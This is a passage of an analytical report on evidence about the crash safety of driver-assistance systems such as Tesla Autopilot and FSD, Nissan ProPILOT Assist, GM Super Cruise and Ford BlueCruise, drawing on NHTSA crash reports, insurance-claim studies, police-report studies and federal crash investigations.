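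Tesla's stated reason is that the fields contain confidential business information. According to Electrek, it has also told regulators that publishing them would cause it "financial harm". A competitor might learn something from a detailed description of how the software behaved, but it is harder to see how that justifies withholding the entire narrative, including facts such as which car hit the other. Redacting the software version also prevents outsiders from separating FSD crashes from Autopilot crashes, so they can't test Tesla's claims about either system.

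NHTSA tells carmakers to request confidentiality only for information that the law protects, and its chief counsel can reject a request. Senator Markey's office asked in a letter why the agency lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes. That overstates the problem, because the location, month, vehicle, type of road and speed before the crash usually remain visible. In its May notice, NHTSA responded to similar complaints by saying that federal law forbids it to release confidential business information and that it would continue to review what companies had marked as confidential.

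### What the reports can reveal

The remaining fields are enough to identify some crashes. Lambert and Electrek convert the time in the federal report to local time, then look for a news story about a fatal crash that matches the time, city and vehicle. All four fatal crashes in July were labeled "Verified Engaged", and Lambert writes that the public had not known Autopilot or FSD was involved in any of them. Under NHTSA's definition, the driver could have taken over up to 30 seconds before impact. This method can establish that a system was in use around the time of a crash, but it rarely shows what the system did.

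Full narratives allow a more systematic analysis. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, describes how an NHTSA team used the narratives and the reported damage to classify 1,493 crashes of automated driving systems. The team could tell whether a car hit something or was hit, what each car was doing beforehand, and whether a safety driver had just taken over. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the automated vehicle was the one struck 94% of the time.

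A comparable public analysis of partial automation would help show whether supervision is failing. For example, it could count the crashes in which the driver took over too late, or those in which another car hit a Tesla from behind and neither the system nor the driver could have done much. Tesla's redactions make this impossible for about 85% of the reports in the file. NHTSA receives the full reports and can look for these patterns itself.

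NHTSA uses the crash reports to look for defects, and the reporting order works best for this purpose. When the agency opened an investigation of FSD, it cited several crashes at red lights and noted that multiple incidents had occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. A cluster like this can reveal a defect without mileage data, because a car that repeatedly runs the same red light has a problem however many miles the rest of the fleet has driven.

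### Proposals to change the order

Several organisations asked NHTSA in 2026 to make the data more useful for research. IIHS (2026) wants every company to report monthly mileage by location. It also asks for one up-to-date record per crash, a ban on redacting entire narratives, and a field for the level of automation in use immediately before impact. That field would separate crashes under automation from crashes in which a person had already taken over.

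IIHS based its requests on a study of driverless cars, and some of them matter less for partial automation. The study had to exclude 78% of the relevant driverless crashes because they were less severe than those people usually report to the police. Minor crashes are less of a problem in the partial automation data, because those crashes enter the federal file only if they meet one of the four triggers. Missing mileage data is at least as serious a problem for partial automation, and it is harder to correct. A carmaker without a data connection to privately owned cars may not know when their owners switch the system on, whereas the operator of a driverless fleet knows when its cars are driving themselves.

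To address crashes missing from the data, Consumer Reports proposes that any carmaker technically able to receive data from its cars be required to identify and report their crashes. This would reduce the advantage a company gains by not looking for crashes. Consumer Reports also argues that details of crashes on public roads should "rarely, if ever," be confidential.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade group, wants to end reporting for partial automation. It argues that the data have limited value without mileage, and that NHTSA already learns of defects from owners' complaints and other mandatory reports. About half of new cars now offer adaptive cruise control with steering assistance, so the work of checking crashes will keep growing. If reporting continues, the Alliance wants a five-second window instead of 30 seconds, in line with UN Regulation 171.

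NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours. At the agency's average labour cost of $126 an hour, all partial automation reports and updates would cost the industry about $1 million a year. The Alliance replies that this leaves out crashes that companies examine but don't have to report. Carmakers submitted about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year to NHTSA from 2018 to 2022. If checking each one took an hour, that would add about $2.3 million a year. The true cost could be higher, because the order also covers crashes that companies learn about in other ways, but it would have to be many times higher to seriously burden an industry of this size.

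The Alliance has a stronger case on data quality, though its argument about missing mileage supports IIHS's proposal at least as well as its own. Other mandatory reports can't easily replace the order because, as NHTSA points out, they are quarterly, depend on someone alleging a defect, and don't identify cars with partial automation.

NHTSA rejected all these proposals for now. It said collecting mileage would change the purpose of the order and increase the burden on companies. It kept the 30-second window to allow for the handover between system and driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the system is in control. Changing the window would also make new reports harder to compare with old ones. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and will reconsider the window then.

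Mileage totals alone would not make carmakers' crash rates comparable. A company that learns of 15% of its crashes would still appear safer than one that learns of 90%, and highway systems would appear safer than those that also drive in cities. Mileage with the system on, broken down by road type and software version, would let outsiders track a single system's crash rate from year to year. Tesla already has these figures, since it gave European regulators FSD mileage for four classes of road.

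## Insurance claims and police-reported crashes

Insurers know which cars they cover and for how long, so their records supply the exposure data missing from NHTSA's crash reports. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) uses these records to measure how driver assistance changes the number of claims. Police reports cover fewer crashes but give more detail about each one, and researchers at IIHS and the University of Michigan have matched them to carmakers' equipment lists. Nearly all of this research consists of equipment studies.

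### How HLDI compares claim frequency

A car's identification number doesn't show all its optional equipment, so HLDI asks the carmaker for a list of the features each car was built with. It matches that list to claims and insured vehicle years, then compares cars of the same model with and without each feature. HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) applies this method to about eight million insured vehicle years.

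HLDI uses regression to adjust for some of the differences between buyers. Its model includes the calendar year, model year, state, number of registered vehicles per square mile and the car's other features. It also includes the driver's age, sex, marital status and insurance risk category. The regression gives each feature a coefficient *b*, which converts to a percentage as follows:

change in claim frequency = e^*b* − 1

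For BMW's package with adaptive cruise control, *b* was −0.0694 for damage to the insured car, which means 6.7% fewer claims.

HLDI analyses each kind of insurance cover separately:

- Collision cover pays for damage to the insured car.
- Property damage liability pays for damage that an at-fault driver does to other people's vehicles and property.
- Bodily injury liability pays for injuries that an at-fault driver causes to other people.
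- Medical payments and personal injury protection pay for injuries to people in the insured car.

Property damage liability is the most useful of these for judging systems that control following distance, because a driver who runs into the car ahead is usually at fault.

HLDI's data don't show whether partial automation was on at the time of a crash or what type of road the crash happened on. IIHS points out that low-speed fender benders make up much of the claims data, so a benefit confined to highways would be hard to see. HLDI also has little information about how each crash happened, so it can't isolate the rear-end crashes and lane departures that partial automation might prevent.

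### BMW's four packages

BMW sold its front crash prevention features in four packages, each with more equipment than the last. The table shows HLDI's estimates for each package relative to cars that had none of these features, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Package | Collision claims | Property damage liability | Bodily injury liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision and lane departure warnings | +1.2% (−3.5 to +6.1) | +2.7% (−4.7 to +10.7) | +6.9% (−12.4 to +30.4) |
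| Warnings and AEB | −7.0% (−8.9 to −5.1) | −12.8% (−15.8 to −9.6) | −18.9% (−26.3 to −10.8) |
| Warnings, AEB and adaptive cruise control | −6.7% (−13.6 to +0.7) | −24.7% (−34.8 to −13.0) | −25.9% (−48.8 to +7.1) |
| Driving Assistant Plus, which adds lane centring | −8.6% (−11.2 to −5.9) | −25.0% (−28.8 to −21.0) | −31.0% (−39.9 to −20.7) |

Only the last package includes partial automation. Cars with it had 25.0% fewer property damage claims than cars with none of the features, while cars missing only lane centring and a cross-traffic alert had 24.7% fewer. Partial automation therefore doesn't seem to reduce these claims further.

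That conclusion is less certain than the two figures suggest, because fewer than 1% of the insured vehicle years came from cars with adaptive cruise control but no lane centring. Dividing one result by the other gives a rate ratio of 1.00 for adding lane centring, with a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 1.16 if the two estimates are treated as independent. HLDI therefore could not have detected a 10% rise or fall in property damage claims due to lane centring.

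The larger reduction, 24.7% rather than 12.8%, could come entirely from better automatic emergency braking (AEB) rather than from adaptive cruise control, which is half of any partial automation system. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) reports that BMW fitted a more capable version of AEB to cars with adaptive cruise control. On some models the basic version worked only up to 35 mph, while the better one worked at any speed.

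### Two readings of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist

HLDI first studied ProPILOT Assist on the 2018 Nissan Rogue, a small SUV, and initially reached a favourable conclusion. HLDI's *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) estimated each feature's additional effect beyond that of the others.

| Feature | Collision claims | Property damage liability | Bodily injury liability | Personal injury protection |
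|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | −2.0% (−5.7 to +1.8) | −8.6% (−14.0 to −2.9) | −5.6% (−23.3 to +16.1) | +1.0% (−10.0 to +13.3) |
| Adaptive cruise control | +1.9% (−2.3 to +6.3) | +4.3% (−2.4 to +11.4) | +8.2% (−14.8 to +37.4) | +7.8% (−5.0 to +22.3) |
| ProPILOT Assist | −1.1% (−8.9 to +7.3) | −11.9% (−23.2 to +1.1) | −43.0% (−70.3 to +9.5) | −27.8% (−46.7 to −2.1) |

On this evidence, HLDI wrote that ProPILOT Assist "is preventing crashes and reducing insurance losses", though it called for more research into how. By 2021, HLDI had added the 2019 model year, and its results had changed. IIHS reports that Rogues with forward collision warning and AEB had 8% fewer property damage liability claims than Rogues without them, but neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist reduced these claims further. Collision claims changed little with any of the features.

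The 2019 figures are weak evidence that ProPILOT Assist affects insurance claims. Only 2% of the insured vehicle years, or about 9,000, came from cars with the system. The confidence intervals included no change for four of the five claim types, including medical payments, and only just excluded it for personal injury protection. If the system had no effect and the five tests were independent, at least one would still appear statistically significant about 23% of the time.

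The 11.9% also overstates what partial automation adds to AEB. It compares ProPILOT cars with cars that had adaptive cruise control, which seemed to have 4.3% more claims than cars without it. Multiplying the two effects (1.043 × 0.881) gives 0.92, so the 2019 estimate for adaptive cruise control and ProPILOT together was an 8% reduction. HLDI suspected that the apparent harm from adaptive cruise control came from how Nissan bundled its features, since the same technology on three other Nissan models had cut property damage claims by 8%.

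The people who bought ProPILOT Assist may have been different too. In 2018 it was an option only on the most expensive Rogue. Collision claims of $12,000 or more averaged $23,629 for cars with ProPILOT Assist and $18,954 for cars with none of the three features. HLDI attributes the difference to the price of the cars. Its regression doesn't include income or driving habits.

### HLDI's Tesla result

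HLDI also examined Tesla's Model S in a 2017 study, which it summarises in its first Nissan bulletin. Tesla added features through software updates, and HLDI couldn't tell which version each car had, so it compared claims from before and after Tesla made Autopilot available. Collision claims were 13% less frequent afterwards, a statistically significant drop, and no other kind of claim changed significantly.

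NHTSA reported the "almost 40%" fall in airbag crashes for this same software release. HLDI found a much smaller effect, and because it measured exposure in insured vehicle years, missing odometer readings didn't affect its result as they did NHTSA's. The two results cover different crashes, since most collision claims involve no airbag deployment, and the effect on severe crashes could be larger. But HLDI's 13% can't be attributed to Autopilot alone, because the updates also added features such as side-collision avoidance. If Autopilot had mainly prevented Teslas from running into other cars, property damage claims should have fallen as well.

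### Cicchino's study of police reports

Cicchino used police reports to examine road type, one of the factors missing from HLDI's analysis. She found crashes in 17 states between 2013 and 2022 that involved the Nissan and BMW cars HLDI had studied. Where the reports gave coordinates, she matched each crash to a road map to see whether it happened on a limited-access road, such as an interstate, where drivers mostly use partial automation.

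She also counted only crashes that the systems might prevent. The first group was rear-end crashes in which the study car hit the vehicle ahead. The second was single-vehicle crashes and same-direction sideswipes, excluding those in which anyone was deliberately changing lanes, merging or turning. To measure exposure, HLDI calculated average daily mileage from odometer readings at services, inspections and sales, then multiplied it by the number of days the cars were insured. The regression adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex.

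The table compares Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist with Rogues that had only the matching crash avoidance feature: AEB for rear-end crashes, and lane departure prevention for lane departures.

| Crash type and road | Crashes with ProPILOT Assist | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, limited-access | 73 | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 26% |
| Rear-end, 35 mph or less | 54 | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) | 43% |
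| Lane departure, limited-access | 69 | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 25% |
| Lane departure, 35 mph or less | 64 | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) | 31% |

On limited-access roads, ProPILOT Assist appeared to prevent a quarter of the relevant crashes. Cicchino included slower roads as a check. Below 37 mph, ProPILOT's lane centring works only when the car is following another vehicle, and drivers seldom use partial automation on local streets, so a benefit from the system should be large on highways and close to zero on slow roads. Instead, the apparent benefit was larger on the slow roads.

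Something else about these cars or their drivers must have reduced crashes on the slow roads, and it probably reduced them on the highways too. Adaptive cruise control works at low speeds, but it can't easily explain the result. On slow roads, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 6.6 rear-end crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 12.1 for Rogues with AEB and adaptive cruise control and 12.0 for Rogues with AEB alone.

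Crashes on slow roads give an estimate of how much of the highway result to discount. If the slow-road ratio of 0.57 reflects only differences between cars and drivers, and those differences matter equally on all roads, then the ratio for the system's own effect on highway rear-end crashes is 0.74 ÷ 0.57, or 1.30, a 30% increase. The same calculation for lane departures gives 1.09. Neither figure is evidence of harm, because the approximate 95% intervals, 0.83 to 2.03 and 0.72 to 1.65, both include 1.

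### Whether the inference holds

Cicchino acknowledges a weakness in this check. She knew where the crashes happened but not how far the cars drove on each kind of road, so she had to divide the crashes on each kind by the car's total mileage. If people with ProPILOT Assist do more of their driving on highways, they will have fewer crashes on slow roads because they drive on them less, and their highway crash rate will look worse than it is.

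People who expect to drive long distances on highways have more reason to buy a highway driving system, so some difference in highway driving is likely. The next table shows how large a difference would matter. It assumes that owners of Rogues with AEB alone drive 30% of their miles on limited-access roads, an invented figure, and that driving on slow roads falls by the same proportion as all other non-highway driving.

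| Highway share of ProPILOT owners' miles | Rear-end rate ratio per highway mile | Rear-end rate ratio per mile on slow roads | First ratio divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.57 | 1.30 |
| 36% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 45% | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

If ProPILOT Assist owners did six percentage points more of their driving on highways than other owners of the same model, the two reductions would be equal, and the corresponding figure for lane departures would fall from 1.09 to 0.83. If the difference were 15 points, ProPILOT Assist would appear to prevent about a third of highway rear-end crashes, beyond whatever makes these cars safer on slow roads. But road mix can't easily explain the whole slow-road result, because ProPILOT owners would have to do about 60% of their driving on highways, twice the share for other owners.

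Cicchino's study therefore casts doubt on the apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist but does not show that the system has no effect. The data support her conclusion that there is "no convincing evidence" of a benefit. IIHS president David Harkey went further, calling partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That comparison implies that partial automation does not affect crashes, but these intervals are wide enough to include a substantial benefit or a substantial harm.

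The BMW results are inconclusive. Cicchino left out BMW's rear-end crashes because of the difference in AEB. On limited-access roads, cars with Driving Assistant Plus had 0.89 times the lane-departure crash rate of cars with lane departure prevention alone (confidence interval 0.68 to 1.17), based on 72 crashes. In the same regression, BMWs with automatic high beams had 17% more lane-departure crashes than those without, a statistically significant difference. Cicchino hadn't expected this, since another carmaker's automatic high beams seem to prevent crashes. Unmeasured differences between cars could easily have effects as large as those she was looking for.

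### The part that headlights played

Headlights were one of the unmeasured differences. IIHS rated the standard headlights on Rogues of this age poor and those in a premium package acceptable. The equipment data didn't show which headlights each car had, but IIHS reports that Cicchino learned from Nissan's marketing materials that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better ones.

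The advantage was greatest at night, as would be expected if headlights were responsible. In the dark, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 43% fewer lane departure crashes on limited-access roads than Rogues with lane departure prevention alone. In daylight, the unadjusted rates differed by 12%, at 5.9 and 6.7 crashes per 100 million miles.

Headlights can account for only part of this. Other IIHS research found that acceptable headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15% compared with poor ones. Even if every ProPILOT car had the better headlights and no other Rogue did, ProPILOT cars would still have about a third fewer of these crashes after adjusting for headlights. That estimate is uncertain because ProPILOT cars had only 21 such crashes. Headlights also matter less for rear-end crashes, since the tail lights of the vehicle ahead are visible anyway. Differences between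 buyers most likely explain the rest, but no study has measured them.

### How much emergency braking prevents

The same methods show a large effect for AEB. In Cicchino's study, Rogues with forward collision warning and AEB had 49% fewer rear-end crashes on limited-access roads than Rogues without them (interval 29% to 64%). The unadjusted difference was 26%. The 49% estimate depends heavily on the adjustment for model year, because AEB was optional in 2017 and standard afterwards.

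A far larger study found the same number. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA is also a partner, pools equipment data from carmakers, not including Tesla. Its *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers to 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. Cars with AEB had 49% fewer crashes in which they hit the vehicle ahead. Newer versions work better, with the reduction growing from 46% in model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% in model years 2021 to 2023.

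PARTS also studied cars that had lane centring along with lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance. This combination reduced single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road, but PARTS describes the effect as low and says it varied with the speed limit. Lane keeping assistance without lane centring also had a low effect. PARTS knew only whether a car had each feature, not how often drivers used it, so infrequent use would weaken the result for lane centring much more than the result for AEB.

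Results for General Motors cars follow the same pattern. UMTRI (2026), the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, worked with GM to match about 12 million vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 to more than 700,000 police-reported crashes. It found the following reductions:

| Feature | Crash type | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| AEB | Hitting the vehicle ahead, with injury | 57% |
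| Front pedestrian braking | Hitting a pedestrian, with injury | 35% |
| Lane keeping assistance | Single vehicle leaving the road, with injury | 14% |
| Lane change alert | Lane change | 13% |

UMTRI didn't need mileage data for this because it used quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how much a group of cars is driven from crashes that a feature shouldn't affect, such as being hit from behind. Suppose cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with AEB do so 43 times. That is a 57% reduction. The method would exaggerate the benefit if sudden automatic braking caused more cars to be hit from behind, but that effect would have to be enormous to explain a drop this large.

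AEB also shows how insensitive insurance claims are to crash prevention. It halves rear-end crashes, but it reduced property damage claims by only 8% in Nissans and 13% in BMWs because those claims include many other incidents. Partial automation can act on even fewer crashes. Cicchino calculates that rear-end and unintended lane-departure crashes on interstates made up only 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021. A system that drivers used for half of their interstate mileage could prevent at most 3% of police-reported crashes, and AEB already prevents some of those. HLDI's failure to find a benefit from partial automation is therefore much weaker evidence than its finding that AEB reduces claims.

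### GM's hands-free system

The Nissan and BMW systems in these studies are early ones that require hands on the wheel. Evidence about newer, hands-free systems comes mainly from GM's Super Cruise. *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) compared Cadillacs with Super Cruise to Cadillacs without it that had the same crash avoidance features. GM paid for the study and employed three of its five authors.

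The researchers started with 2,351 crashes from 12 states. Only 276 were of a suitable type and on roads where Super Cruise works, and just 18 of those involved a car equipped with it. Of the 18, 11 were rear-end crashes or lane departures of the kind they wanted to study. For eight of those 11, GM's connected-car data showed whether Super Cruise had been in use. In one of the eight, it had been in use at or near the time of the crash.

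This made it possible to study the effect of using Super Cruise as well as the effect of having it installed. Owners had it on for about 18% of their driving on compatible roads, so if it had no effect, about 18% of the crashes should have happened with it on. One of the eight crashes did (12.5%), which is no evidence of a difference. But the sample was too small for any result to show a benefit. Even if the system had no effect, all eight crashes would happen with it off about 20% of the time. Four or more crashes with it on would have suggested danger, since chance alone would produce that only 4% of the time.

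Leslie and colleagues also ran six comparisons of how often equipped cars appeared among the crashes, and six regressions using quasi-induced exposure. None showed a significant difference. They warn that this does not definitively establish "no effect", and note that drivers tend to use Super Cruise in lighter traffic, which would bias their use study in the system's favour.

Owners vary greatly in how much they use Super Cruise. LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, in *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, followed thousands of GM cars through their data connections. According to Cicchino's account, 28% of the cars with Super Cruise never used it, and nearly half of the rest used it for less than a tenth of the distance they drove on compatible roads. Studies of cars equipped with Super Cruise therefore include many whose owners rarely or never use it.

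LeBlanc and colleagues also found that, in similar conditions, hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than with manual driving or adaptive cruise control alone. That is more encouraging than the crash data, but a drop in hard braking may not mean an equal drop in crashes. Tesla's AEB events, for example, fell by much more than its collisions did.

A second study, *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System* (LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, 2024), covers 5,829 cars from model year 2021, whose version of Super Cruise also works on divided roads with junctions. Even that many cars would have only about six highway rear-end crashes a year in total, assuming each drives 12,000 miles a year and they crash as often as Rogues with ProPILOT Assist.

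### Discounts for FSD miles

In 2026 some American drivers could get cheaper insurance for the miles they drove on FSD. Such a discount is stronger evidence of safety than an advertisement, because an insurer that underestimates the risk loses money. But the discount makes sense for an insurer as long as FSD miles produce fewer claims, whether or not FSD is the reason.

FSD miles would be cheaper to insure even if the system prevented no crashes, because a larger share of them are on highways. In Tesla's 2025 data for North America, this difference in road mix alone accounted for a 22% lower rate of major collisions. If insurance claims followed the same pattern, an insurer could offer a discount of about a fifth and still cover its costs. It could offer a larger discount if FSD users were careful drivers, if it charged more for manual miles, or if it accepted temporary losses to attract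 Tesla owners.

An insurer could provide much better evidence by publishing a comparison of all claims from drivers who use FSD with all claims from owners of the same model who don't. The two groups might still differ in other ways, as buyers of the Nissan Rogue probably did.

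## Investigations of individual crashes

Investigators who have a car's video, data logs and braking record can work out what the system and the driver did in the last few seconds before a crash. Crash rates and insurance claims can show whether cars with partial automation crash less often, but they lack this detail. A crash under partial automation often requires both the system to mishandle a hazard and the driver to miss the chance to correct it. An investigation can show how these two failures are connected, for example when a system's design encourages drivers to stop watching, but not how often this happens per mile.

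### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after a series of crashes at existing emergency scenes, and closed the case, EA22-002, on 25 April 2024. The agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA studied video, event data and logs in depth for 446 of them, from January 2018 to August 2022. For the other 510, from the following year, it relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts.

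| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip with Autosteer on | 145 | 0 |
| Driver overrode Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Test version of FSD in use | 75 | 1 |
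| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. For 109 of the frontal crashes, it could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

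At 70 mph a car covers about 510 feet in five seconds, which is usually enough distance for an alert driver to stop on a dry road. In 135 crashes with usable data, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. In July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, and NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the trailer in time to avoid it.

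Early in NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot crashes, Fortune (2022) reported the agency's finding that many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla's attention checks required, but did not act to avoid the crash. On average, Autopilot shut off less than a second before impact, which left far too little time to react for a driver who wasn't already watching the road.

In the accidental overrides, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer, but cruise control kept the car at speed. A driver who hadn't noticed might then let the car drift out of the lane. In 43 of the 55 override crashes that NHTSA studied in depth, the car crashed less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off. When NHTSA tested other carmakers' systems, they paused lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it. Autosteer instead resisted the driver's steering before switching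 off, which NHTSA thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that weak checks on drivers' attention and a system that inspired confidence left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what Autopilot could do. There is strong evidence that both the driver and the system failed in these crashes. There is weaker evidence that Autopilot made the drivers inattentive, because NHTSA did not compare them with people who crashed while driving manually, some of whom also fail to brake. The override crashes are the clearest evidence of a design problem, because drivers can mistakenly rely on Autosteer only in a car that has it.

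### How severity selects the crashes

Of the 211 frontal crashes, 6% were fatal, while none of the 256 override and loss-of-grip crashes were. So a study of only fatal crashes would have missed two of the three problems NHTSA identified.

Investigators also rarely see the cases in which supervision works. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system fails to brake for 1,000 stationary vehicles and the driver takes over in time for 990 of them. An investigator who examines the ten resulting crashes will find an inattentive driver in every one, although drivers prevented 99% of the potential crashes. Crash investigations also omit crashes that the system prevented, perhaps by keeping a drowsy driver in the lane.

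Milder crashes also often go unexamined. Tesla's cars mostly alert the company only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deployed in 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021. Investigations therefore overrepresent the most severe crashes. They can identify a dangerous design, but the proportion of inattentive drivers in them is weak evidence of how common inattention is among drivers in general.

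### The recall and its effect

Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot in December 2023, conceding that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes, which Tesla made through a software update:

- an optional setting that lets drivers switch Autopilot on with one pull instead of two, and makes a steering override cancel cruise control as well as Autosteer
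- stricter attention checks near traffic controls away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y

On the day it closed the original investigation, NHTSA opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override, so all three problems had persisted. NHTSA also tested a car with its cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. In cars already on the road, the single-pull setting was off by default, and owners who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving.

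The 20 crashes don't show whether the problem became less common. NHTSA had counted 216 such crashes in roughly the last year of its main analysis, and at that pace about 75 would have occurred between the recall and the new investigation. Twenty is far fewer, but NHTSA called its count preliminary, and many cars received the update only partway through the period. Tesla's own figures are also inconclusive. The distance driven between Autopilot crashes rose by 22% from the third quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024, then fell by 10% over the following year.

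NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly Autopilot mileage with and without the update, which would allow a proper comparison of crash rates before and after it. Tesla asked for its entire first response to be kept confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2024). Koopman told Transport Topics that NHTSA's letter showed the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems.

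NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 98.8% of the recalled cars as having received the update by the end of 2025. NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion about whether the update worked.

### FSD and traffic violations

In the typical frontal Autopilot crash, the hazard was already on the road and neither the system nor the driver responded. NHTSA's investigation of FSD concerns hazards that the system creates. It began on 7 October 2025 and covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, none of them fatal, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

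The most common allegations were that FSD drove through red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Six of the crashes followed a red-light violation, and in some cases FSD had apparently stopped at the light before moving again. Other reports described a car going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a lane meant for going straight.

NHTSA wants to know whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene. If a stopped car suddenly moves into a junction, even an attentive driver may need a second or two to realise that it won't stop again. Better attention monitoring, the main remedy for Autopilot, would not fully solve that problem.

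Of the 58 incidents, 44 came from owners' complaints, and only three of those involved a crash. In the other 41, the driver may have intervened, other road users may have avoided the car, or there may have been nobody to hit. The remaining 14 incidents came from crash reports and media stories, and 11 of them were crashes. The proportion of crashes differs greatly between the two groups, and neither proportion shows how often a violation ends in a collision, because most owners probably never report an error they have corrected.

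NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed request for information on 3 December 2025 (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*). According to 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla's FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*, the number of alleged violations had risen to at least 80 by then, and Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to respond. The investigation was still open in March 2026, when Electrek reported that NHTSA had moved a separate FSD case to engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. That case concerns FSD's response to poor visibility and covers nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA was also examining six other incidents that might be related.

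### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot order recalls, examined two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free system. In both, a Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid it. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs what the drivers were doing.

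The Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of an interstate in San Antonio on 24 February 2024, killing the Honda's driver. The road was lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver, who was controlling her own speed, had seen it and changed lanes. The Ford's driver was looking mainly at the central screen, which was showing directions to a charging station. The car had warned him to watch the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. In the last five seconds, he looked ahead for about one second in total, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds.

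The monitoring system still classified him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence. Ford had designed it to restart its timer whenever a driver glanced at the road, however briefly. A driver could therefore look away repeatedly, with only brief glances at the road, without triggering a warning.

The Philadelphia crash, on 3 March 2024, killed two people whose cars were stationary in the left lane of Interstate 95. The Ford was travelling at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. In a camera image, she appears to be holding a phone in front of her, so the monitoring system registered her eyes as on the road.

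At that speed, the stopped cars would have been visible for about five seconds, compared with 7.9 seconds at the speed limit. But another car had just swerved around them and may have blocked her view. The Ford recorded only the last two seconds of its sensor data, and the NTSB couldn't determine when the other car had moved. The data show that the Ford detected a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact.

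NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation. That explanation is more convincing for San Antonio, where the driver was sober and kept using the screen after two warnings. A person steering manually would have had to look up often enough to stay in the lane, though people do crash while using screens in ordinary cars. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, speeding and probably using a phone, so she might well have crashed without Ford's BlueCruise. Still, BlueCruise let drivers set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the limit and use hands-free mode in work zones, and NTSB named the system's poor speed control as a contributing factor.

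NTSB recommended that Ford detect repeated short distractions and distinguish drivers looking at the road from drivers looking at a phone held in their line of sight. It also asked Ford to require that AEB be on whenever BlueCruise is in use. AEB probably wouldn't have prevented these two crashes, because the Fords' version likely couldn't handle approaching stationary vehicles at highway speed at night.

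### Fatal crashes in Tesla's federal reports

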